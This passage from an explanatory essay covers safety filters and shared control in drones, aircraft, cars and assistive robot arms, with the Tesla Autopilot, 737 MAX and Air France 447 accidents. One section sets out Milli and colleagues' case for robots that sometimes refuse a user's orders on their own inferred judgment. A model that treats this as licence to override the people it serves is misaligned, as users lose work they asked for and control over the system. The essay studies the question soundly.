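Their method learns when the force begins and how strong it is. It doesn't learn a personal safety margin, because the minimum clearance stays fixed. If h is the drone's distance from an obstacle beyond that clearance, the safe command must satisfy

acceleration of h ≥ −k₁ · h − k₂ · (rate of change of h).

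Suppose h is 2 metres, the drone is approaching at 1 metre per second, and the user wants to hold that speed. With k₁ = 1 and k₂ = 3, the right side is −2 + 3 = 1, so the safe command brakes at 1 m/s² and the user feels a push. With k₁ = 2, the right side is −4 + 3 = −1, so holding a steady speed satisfies the constraint and the user feels nothing.

Few people could choose such numbers directly, so the operator flies once, then watches a replay while feeling the recorded forces and makes them stronger or weaker at a few moments. Software fills in the preferred force between those moments, then searches for the values of k₁ and k₂ that best reproduce it.

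In one recorded simulator flight, learning a single pair of values reduced the mean squared error between the generated and preferred forces by 19.4%, and learning separate pairs for the two most relevant types of object reduced it by 23.1%. Most of the error therefore remained, even though Zhang and Tron tested the values on the same recording they learned them from. They ran no participant study, so nobody knows yet whether personalised forces prevent collisions or whether people like them.

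In another test, with a real drone among three obstacles, the operator asked for a stronger force near one, a weaker force near another and none near the third, and the learned forces matched those requests. Letting operators choose the force is reasonable for a post they know well, but it would be a bad idea to let them switch off the warning near people. Even a strong warning leaves the decision with an operator who may not understand what the warning is about.

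### When the assistance is the hazard

The filters above protect against mistakes by the user. In *Barrier Functions Against Safety Drift in Shared Control*, Uzun and Yildiz (2026) instead filter only the automation's command to an aircraft. The elevator, which pitches the nose up or down, receives the sum of this filtered command and the pilot's, so the pilot's command always reaches it unchanged.

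Some shared-control systems adjust their assistance to the pilot's workload, but faulty assistance changes the workload too. Suppose a rule lets workload rise by at most 10% over its value a minute earlier, and a fault raises it by 9% a minute. The increase never breaks the rule, although workload more than doubles in ten minutes. This is *safety drift*, in which a fault shifts the limit that was meant to contain it.

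A fixed limit wouldn't drift, but it would be too low for a difficult manoeuvre or too high for an easy one. Uzun and Yildiz therefore run a model of the same pilot flying the same manoeuvre without assistance, and allow workload to vary within a band around the model's. The band moves with the difficulty of the task, but a fault in the automation can't move it, because the model receives nothing from the automation. They define workload as

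w = y² + (rate of change of y)²,

where y is the pilot's command, so large and rapid commands both count as work. The band also has a lower edge, since a pilot with too little to do may lose track of the situation.

Another condition keeps the aircraft's state close to that of the unassisted model. Let e be the difference between the two states, and let E be a weighted measure of its size. The filter picks the assistance nearest to what the automation proposed while keeping workload within its band and E below a limit.

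Zero assistance always satisfies these conditions if the flight starts within them. Without assistance, the aircraft and the model follow the same equations, and the weights in E keep the gap between them from growing. The band is wide enough to allow for any difference in workload that the remaining gap could cause. The filter can therefore always withdraw the automation without breaking its own limits. The proof assumes a well-trained pilot who keeps the aircraft stable without help.

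Uzun and Yildiz simulated an F-16 following a changing pitch angle, with the automation switched on after ten seconds. They tested the automation when it worked properly and with four faults. The table gives the change in tracking error compared with the pilot alone.

| Assistance | Without the filter | With the filter |
|---|---|---|
| Working normally | −30.2% | −12.9% |
| Steadily growing error | +13.8% | +0.9% |
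| Stuck at one command | +7.5% | −0.5% |
| Opposite direction | +61.9% | +11.1% |
| 35 times too strong | +76.7% | −13.3% |

The filter contained every fault, but it also removed more than half the benefit of working assistance. In the last row, the filtered automation still helped, probably because its commands were in the right direction and wrong only in size. When the error grew steadily, the workload limits in an earlier version of the method shifted with the fault, while the new limits did not.

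The simulated pilot is a set of equations with fixed values. A real pilot might get tired, become confused by the fault or start to fight it. The unassisted model would then no longer describe what that pilot could do alone.

### Who is the safe fallback?

The racing and F-16 filters rest on opposite assumptions.

| | Racing filter | F-16 filter |
|---|---|---|
| Whose command it can change | The driver's | The automation's |
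| Expected source of danger | A misjudged corner | Faulty assistance |
| Fallback | The emergency policy drives | The pilot flies alone |
| What has to be true | The sensors and learned safety estimate are right | The pilot can manage without help |

The machine is the better fallback when it detects the danger reliably and the person reacts too slowly or lacks the skill. Many of the racing drivers would have been poor fallbacks, as would Schaff and Walter's imitation pilots, which crashed almost every time they flew without help.

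The person is the better fallback when a sensor or the software has failed and the person is skilled, alert and already in control. Uzun and Yildiz point to the Boeing 737 MAX, where faulty sensor data led the automation to intervene repeatedly against the pilots, with catastrophic results. A safety filter in a race car could brake for a nonexistent corner because of a faulty sensor, and the driver would be unable to override it.

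An important condition for withdrawing assistance is that the user is already in control. The simulated F-16 pilot never stops flying, so withdrawing the assistance changes only how much help the pilot gets, whereas someone reading a book in a self-driving car would have to take over the driving. The F-16 guarantee also covers only workload and deviation from the unassisted flight, not collision with the ground, so a pilot flying calmly towards an unseen mountain would meet all its conditions.

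Neither fallback is enough for Sally's arm, because she controls only the wrist and the policy controls only where the arm moves. If the automation withdraws or Sally freezes while hot tea is pouring near a hand, the other can't both level the cup and move it away. With partitioned control, the designer therefore has to decide who can take over the missing part in an emergency. One option is to let the machine level the wrist when it detects a hand below, and to give Sally a button that she can press if the detector fails, which stops the pouring and moves the cup clear.

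### The case against blind obedience

Both filters assign the fallback in advance. Milli and colleagues ask whether a robot could instead decide, order by order, when obeying serves its user. Their argument has four premises:

1. The person and the robot want the same outcome, so they share one reward.
2. The person knows what that reward is, but the robot doesn't.
3. The robot can learn about it from the person's orders.
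4. The person sometimes gives orders that don't serve it.

A robot that always obeys can do no better than its orders, so it will sometimes do worse than it could if people sometimes give mistaken orders. A robot that treats orders as evidence can work out what the person is trying to achieve and, if it is designed to serve that person, use that knowledge for their benefit. Milli and colleagues prove that the best such robot does at least as well on average as an obedient one over a series of decisions in which one action doesn't affect the next situation. In that setting, it should obey every order only if the person never makes mistakes.

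The robot needs a model of mistakes to interpret orders. In theirs, the probability of an order rises with its value to the person:

P(order a) ∝ exp(value of a / β),

where a larger β means more random orders. Suppose Sally either wants to water her flowers, in which case tipping the cup is worth +4, or wants to keep it level, in which case tipping is worth −4. Not tipping is worth 0 in both cases, and β is 2. She then orders a tip with probability 0.88 if she wants to pour and 0.12 if she doesn't.

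If the arm starts with a 10% belief that she wants to pour, one order raises this to 45%. Tipping still has a slightly negative expected value, so the arm refuses. A second order raises the belief to 86%, and the arm complies. The initial refusal protects her from a possible slip, but she has to repeat herself once.

The robot could also ignore its starting belief and act on whichever wish best explains her orders. It would then tip the cup at once. Milli and colleagues prove that such a robot follows a person's first order whenever any other preference-inferring robot would. It also acts the same way even if its designers misjudge how error-prone people are.

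All this depends on the robot having the right list of things that people might want. If the arm's model doesn't include a wish to water flowers, the arm will treat every order to tip the cup as a mistake, however often Sally repeats it. A robot whose model omits something the person cares about obeys too little, and may do worse than one that always obeys. Adding irrelevant features makes the robot more obedient, but it still does better than a blindly obedient one. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend models with too many features over models with too few. They also suggest using the person's first order to check for missing features. A robot that gives the person the benefit of the doubt should nearly always follow that order, so if it is about to refuse, its model is probably missing something and it should defer.

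### The cup and the face

Sally's pour fits the premises well because she knows what she wants and the arm has to infer it from her wrist command. But the arm should count one continuous turn of the wrist as a single order, or ask her to confirm it with the switch that permits pouring. If it reads the wrist 30 times a second and treats every reading as a new decision, a slipped hand will look like a firm wish to pour after two readings, which take less than a tenth of a second.

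The premises fail in two ways when the robot's arm is near a bystander's face. Even if Sally and the robot share a reward, it may not include the bystander's interests, and if Sally wanted to hit someone, a perfectly helpful robot would help her.

The other problem arises even if Sally means no harm. The model of mistakes assumes that the person knows the situation and occasionally slips, so orders that go strongly against her own preferences should be extremely rare. Suppose contact with the face is worth −100 to Sally and stopping is worth 0. With β at 2, the model gives her a probability of about 2 in 10²² of ordering the push by mistake. If the model also includes the possibility that she wants contact and values it at +4, and the arm initially gives that possibility a one-in-a-billion chance, a single push makes the arm almost certain that she wants to hit the bystander. The far more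 likely explanation is that she hasn't seen the face, but the model doesn't include that possibility.

Giving the user the benefit of the doubt would therefore be dangerous, but designers can prevent this by leaving the wish for contact out of the robot's model of what she might want. No preference in the model would then justify her push, and the arm would refuse however often she repeated it. Leaving out wishes about water would wrongly block the pour, so designers should include a wide range of those and none that involve hurting people.

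If Sally owns an assistive arm, she may want it to hold a cup to her lips, but a speed limit that reaches zero 10 cm from any person would prevent this. She can accept a small risk to herself that she can't accept for a bystander, so the arm could let her permit a slow, gentle approach to her own mouth. It would then have to identify whose face is in front of the cup, and refuse if it couldn't.

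## How can users learn what the robot does at its limits?

Sally can plan around an arm that blocks her, stops or pushes back, but only if she knows beforehand which it will do. Drivers and pilots have faced the same problem, with much more serious consequences.

### A driver who pressed the accelerator

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S towards a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida. Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, was steering and limiting the speed to 45 miles per hour. McGee pressed the accelerator and sped up to 62 while Autopilot kept steering. He then dropped his phone and reached for it. The car ran through the junction into a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo, who were standing next to it.

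This was partitioned control, in which McGee set the speed with the accelerator and the software steered. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025), about 66 seconds before the crash McGee received an alert that cruise control would not brake. While he was reaching for his phone, the car detected a stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but did not warn him about them or brake. Autopilot aborted and a last visual alert appeared 1.65 seconds before impact, when the car was travelling at 62 miles per hour and was about 46 metres from the point of impact. The two sides disagreed about whether pressing the accelerator had disabled automatic emergency braking.

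They also disagreed about what McGee had expected. He testified that he knew the car was not self-driving, that it would not stop at stop signs and that driving safely was his job. The plaintiffs pointed to his other testimony that he thought it would stop for a parked car. A driver can accept responsibility and still count on the machine to catch a mistake. Stempel (2025) reports that the judge cited McGee's expectation that Autopilot would avoid the collision as a reason not to automatically hold him solely responsible.

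In August 2025, a jury found Tesla 33% to blame for a fatal Autopilot crash and ordered it to pay $243 million (Bloomberg Law, *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Over Fatal Autopilot Crash (Correct)*, 2025). Tesla argued that a pre-trial agreement reduced the sum to $172 million, but the plaintiffs disputed this (Michigan Public, 2025). The trial judge upheld the verdict in February 2026 (The Daily Record, *Judge upholds $243M verdict against Tesla over fatal Autopilot crash*, 2026).

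The case then went to the Eleventh Circuit federal appeals court, where it was still pending in late 2026. Tesla blames the recklessness of the driver, McGee (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*). The victims' side argues that Tesla misled him about Autopilot's safety and that defects contributed to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The verdict doesn't settle how much his expectations mattered, and the plaintiffs' own expert accepted that he could have dropped his phone and crashed without Autopilot.

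### Pilots whose aircraft changed the rules

The Boeing 737 MAX had an automatic trim function, MCAS, that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated that the nose was too high. Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manuals and training. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor repeatedly triggered it on Lion Air flight 610, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board.

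The pilots could interrupt MCAS with a switch on the control column, but it started again five seconds after they released the switch. Pulling back on the column stopped automatic nose-down trim on earlier 737s, but it did not stop MCAS. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times. Indonesia's transport safety committee concluded in its 2019 final report that the missing information had made it harder for the crew to respond properly. A day earlier, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft and landed safely after cutting off the electric trim, so even pilots who had never heard of MCAS could survive the fault.

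Airbus aircraft have *flight envelope protection*, software that limits the pilot's commands so that the aircraft stays within safe angles and speeds. In normal operation, a pilot who pulls back fully on the stick can't stall the aircraft. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of Air France flight 447. Without reliable speed readings, the software switched to a mode that had no stall protection. One pilot kept pulling the nose up, the aircraft stalled, and all 228 people on board died.

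The French accident investigators suggested in their 2012 final report that this pilot may have shared a common belief that the aircraft could not stall, though this can only be conjecture. But the stall warning would have confused even someone who took it seriously. It stopped when the measured speed fell below 60 knots, because the software then rejected the sensor data. It started again when the pilot correctly lowered the nose.

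Engineers wrote MCAS and the Airbus modes as explicit rules, and Tesla deliberately designed the car to keep steering while the driver pressed the accelerator, so none of these accidents is purely a case of a learned policy. But a learned policy can cause the same automation surprise. The pilots and the driver knew their machines from ordinary operation and had to predict what they would do in conditions where different rules applied. McGee changed the rules himself by pressing the accelerator, as Sally does when she tips the cup, while a failed sensor changed them for the pilots.

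Teaching users is harder when the robot runs a learned policy. Boeing could have described MCAS in a paragraph, but nobody has written down what Sally's arm does with a tipped cup, so somebody has to put the arm in that state, see what it does, and then show her.

### Demonstrations that separate two rewards

Since a user can't watch everything, designers have to choose which runs to show. In *Enabling Robots to Communicate their Objectives*, Huang and colleagues let an algorithm choose. It models a viewer who considers many possible reward weights θ and updates their probability after watching paths ξ₁, ξ₂ and so on:

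P(θ | ξ₁, …, ξₙ) ∝ P(θ) · P(ξ₁ | θ) · … · P(ξₙ | θ).

The algorithm then picks the scenes that make the robot's true weights most probable in the viewer's mind.

Everything depends on P(ξ | θ), how well a path fits a reward in the viewer's judgement. A perfect reasoner rules out every reward under which the path isn't the best one. For such a viewer, the algorithm needed only one driving scene out of 21,216. People can't tell the best path from one that is nearly as good, so the researchers also tried models that are more forgiving. In one,

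P(ξ | θ) ∝ e^(−λd),

where d is the reward that the path gives up compared with the best path under θ, and λ sets how sharply the viewer notices the loss.

A perfect reasoner can't tell the robots with penalties of 2 and 3 in the forbidden zone apart from solo runs, but can from one run that starts inside the zone. A person may learn less from that run. Suppose λ is 0.5 and the viewer starts out undecided between the two penalties. A robot with a penalty of 3 would give up 6 points by going on through the zone, so a viewer who sees the robot do this becomes 95% sure that the penalty is 2. A robot with a penalty of 2 would give up only 1 point by turning back, so a viewer who sees that becomes only 62% sure that the penalty is 3.

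A better demonstration makes the rejected choice look clearly worse. If the safe part of the way back takes 24 steps instead of 22, the robot with a penalty of 3 still turns back, but one with a penalty of 2 would now give up 3 points by turning back. The viewer's confidence rises to 82%. So the designer has to decide where in the zone the robot starts as carefully as whether to start it there.

In the driving study, participants gained points for confidence in correct predictions and lost them for confidence in wrong ones. The best forgiving model assumed that people rule out a reward function only if its best path looks clearly different from what they saw. Examples based on this model taught people better than examples meant for a perfect reasoner (p = 0.025), but not significantly better than runs from random scenes (p = 0.23).

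One-sided examples had misled people, so the researchers also required the algorithm to show both strategies for each choice. The best model's examples then beat the random ones (p = 0.049). This result is encouraging but not firm, because it would not be significant after correcting for the number of comparisons they made. For Sally, it suggests showing the arm's response to a level cup and to a tipped one, rather than another hundred smooth deliveries.

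### Critical states, failures and recoveries

Another approach is to show the moments when the robot's choice matters most. Huang, Bhatia and colleagues (2018), in *Establishing Appropriate Trust via Critical States*, call a state critical if the best action is much better than the average one:

max Q(s, a) − average Q(s, a) > t,

where Q(s, a) is the policy's learned estimate of the reward that follows action a, and t is a threshold. Suppose an arm can carry on, slow down or stop. In open space, these actions might have values of 40, 39 and 38, so the gap between the best and the average is 1. With a hand in the way, the values might be −100, −40 and 20, and the gap is 60. The second state is worth showing to a user.

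In the main study, 60 online participants learned about two simulated cars driving on a motorway. One had trained for longer and could handle some simple traffic that the other could not, though their crash rates were similar, at one per 700 and one per 640 time steps. Some participants watched a minute of driving, some saw random states and some saw ten critical states. The researchers asked everyone when they would take over. Only people who had seen critical states chose to take over significantly more from the worse car (p = 0.001). They also took over less often overall. Their trust ratings leaned the same way, but not significantly.

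An earlier study with 72 people used the video game Pong and five made-up sets of critical states, one correct and four with one mistake each. When a set showed the paddle moving the wrong way, people trusted the policy much less and took over more, even in a situation that was only weakly critical. So people learn something from a single failure, but they may become wary of more situations than it warrants. When a set left out a dangerous situation that the policy had not recognised as critical, trust did not fall significantly. Almost half the people who had watched the policy act correctly in a critical state would still have taken over in a similar one.

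These omissions are the problem for shared control. The researchers collected their critical states by letting the cars drive alone for 10,000 time steps. If designers did the same with Sally's arm, the list would contain few or no tipped cups, because only she tips them that far. The list would also leave out a bystander's face if the arm's reward had no term for people. The user would have to notice what is missing, and the Pong players were bad at that. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their method demands considerable mental effort from the user, who also has to know the task well.

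Designers can reduce the burden by collecting states while people steer the robot, including some who try odd things. They should choose states by possible harm as well as by Q, since a policy's estimates are unreliable away from its usual route. Sally's introduction to the arm could then show what happens when a cup tips, when she lets go of the wrist, when an attempt ends with beads on the table, and when a dummy hand makes the arm stop. She also needs to know how to get the arm moving again.

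### Warnings and explanations during use

Sally may need what she learned from a demonstration months later, so the arm should also warn her when she approaches a limit. The warning must come before a filter would start braking, so that she has time to react. If a robot moving at 6 metres per second needs 3 metres to brake, and its user takes 1.5 seconds to respond, it travels another 6 × 1.5 = 9 metres before braking begins, so the warning has to come 12 metres from the obstacle. It will therefore sound in many situations that would have ended safely, and a user who hears it at every wall may start to ignore it.

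Timing was also a weakness in the Tesla crash. The alert about braking appeared when McGee overrode the speed limit, but not when the car detected the stop sign a minute later. A driver needs both alerts, and the second should have been loud because McGee wasn't looking at the dashboard. A warning should also last as long as the danger does. The Air France warning stopped when the situation became too extreme for the sensors.

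A force on the joystick, as in the personalised system of Zhang and Tron, can warn Sally while she watches the cup. It indicates which way to move, but not why. The drivers in *Safety with Agency* also received visual cues about interventions, but both filters used the same rule to display them, so the study can't show whether the cues helped.

There is better evidence for showing users the robot's guess about what they want. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people steered a Kinova Gen3 arm with a game controller while software guessed which object they were after and blended in its own commands. In four of the six conditions, the system also revealed its guess on a screen or through headphones, giving either the top guess alone or several candidates with confidence scores. The assistance was the same in every condition that included it.

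Feedback significantly improved how well the robot's guess matched the user's goal and reduced corrections, but more information was not always better. When people put groceries on a shelf, 52% preferred the screen showing all the candidates. In a more cluttered recycling task, only 16% did, while 48% preferred the screen showing just the top guess. Showing all the candidates did not consistently improve trust either.

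Without such feedback, users discover a misunderstanding only once the arm is well off course, according to *Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026). The paper proposes making the arm's movements themselves clearer. But users who know which goal the robot has guessed may still not know its safety limits. The display in Belsare and colleagues' study would show Sally that the arm is heading for the flower bed, but not that it won't tip the cup there.

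*Model Reconciliation through Explainability and Collaborative Recovery in Assistive Robotics* (2026) comes closer to explaining a refusal. Its wheelchair-mounted arm records which actions are blocked and which conditions each one still lacks, and it can consult this record when the user asks about an action. With such a record, Sally's arm could tell her "I can't tip the cup because there is a hand below it", and she would know that moving the hand is enough. This works for explicit constraints, but a policy that avoids pouring because of its training has no list of unmet conditions to report.

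### Practice with the protection on

Users also learn by trying things, which is dangerous with a machine that crashes easily, but a safety filter can make practice possible. Broad, Murphey and Argall (2019) tested this in *Operation and Imitation under Safety-Aware Shared Control* with 20 people playing a version of Lunar Lander. Participants had to fly the craft across a boundary by any route they liked.

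The assistance had no information about where the pilot wanted to go. It calculated a command u_a that would keep the craft upright and clear of obstacles, then compared it with the pilot's command u_h:

- If the craft was too close to an obstacle, the software executed u_a.
- Otherwise, it executed u_h if u_h · u_a ≥ 0, meaning that the two commands did not point in opposing directions.
- If they did, it executed neither.

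With assistance, 96.0% of flights succeeded, compared with 38.5% without it. Successful assisted flights took longer than successful unassisted ones, for example 27 seconds instead of 15.5 in the open scene, and ended at lower speed and closer to upright.

To see whether people had learned anything, the researchers compared the unassisted flights of the ten people who started without assistance to those of the ten who had already flown with it.

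| Scene | Unassisted flights came first | Assisted flights came first |
|---|---|---|
| Open space | 67% | 77% |
| Moving obstacles | 35% | 44% |
| Narrow passage | 0% | 18% |
| All scenes | 34% | 46% |

The difference was significant only for the narrow passage (p < 0.005). Over all scenes, it narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06). The comparison is also flawed because the second group had already made ten assisted attempts in each scene, while the first group had not practised. No group practised for the same length of time without assistance. The study therefore suggests that practice with a filter is better than no practice, but it doesn't show whether it is as good as ordinary practice.

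Learning to fly didn't necessarily teach the participants what the machine does at its limits, and a filter can hide that behaviour. If a filter had kept the volunteers in the flower study from tipping the cup, none of them would have found out how the arm moves when it spills. Sally should practise first with the spilling rule off and beads in the cup, and then with the rule on, so that she learns how both the arm and the filter respond.

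### Attention, rare events and updates

Even a good warning can fail to change what people do. In his three months with the car, McGee received 23 "strikeouts" for inattentive driving. According to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida, he often pulled over after one, put the car in Park and back in Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On his last trip, he had already received one strikeout and five audible warnings. Tesla had recorded this behaviour but had not given him extra training or significantly restricted his use of the feature. The owner's manual on the touchscreen warned that Autosteer was for highways and limited-access roads, but drivers could switch it on where he crashed.

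Rare responses are hard to learn from everyday use. If a robot does something unusual in one delivery out of 1,000, a user who has watched 500 deliveries has a 61% chance of never having seen it (0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61). Demonstrations help, but people forget what they saw once and never needed. The responses that need the most frequent practice are therefore the rare ones that leave users little time to think.

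What users have learned can also become wrong. Pilots knew from earlier 737 models that pulling the column back would stop automatic trim, but on the 737 MAX it no longer always did. A software update can make Sally's knowledge wrong overnight. A retrained policy may carry cups as before but respond differently once she tips one. Similarly, a small change in the forbidden-zone penalty leaves the detour unchanged but reverses what the robot does inside the zone. Before releasing an update, engineers could run the old and new policies from the same user-created states and compare their actions. They could then show users the few cases that differ, or keep the old response where the new one is no better.

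Another difficulty is that users come to rely on protection that works well. In Broad and colleagues' other study with 20 people, drivers became less careful when the filter was on. The court order summarises findings by the US road safety regulator, which criticised Autopilot for combining a high degree of control over the car with weak checks on how drivers used it. An expert for the plaintiffs attributed McGee's crash to complacency and confusion about what the system could do. She had no scientific study to show that the name "Autopilot" confused users, though in a survey Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

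Designers can decide which limits users need to learn. Sally can learn within minutes how her robot arm pours, and if she forgets, she spills some water. But the limit on how close the arm gets to a child's hand has to work even if she has forgotten it, because she may not have noticed the child.
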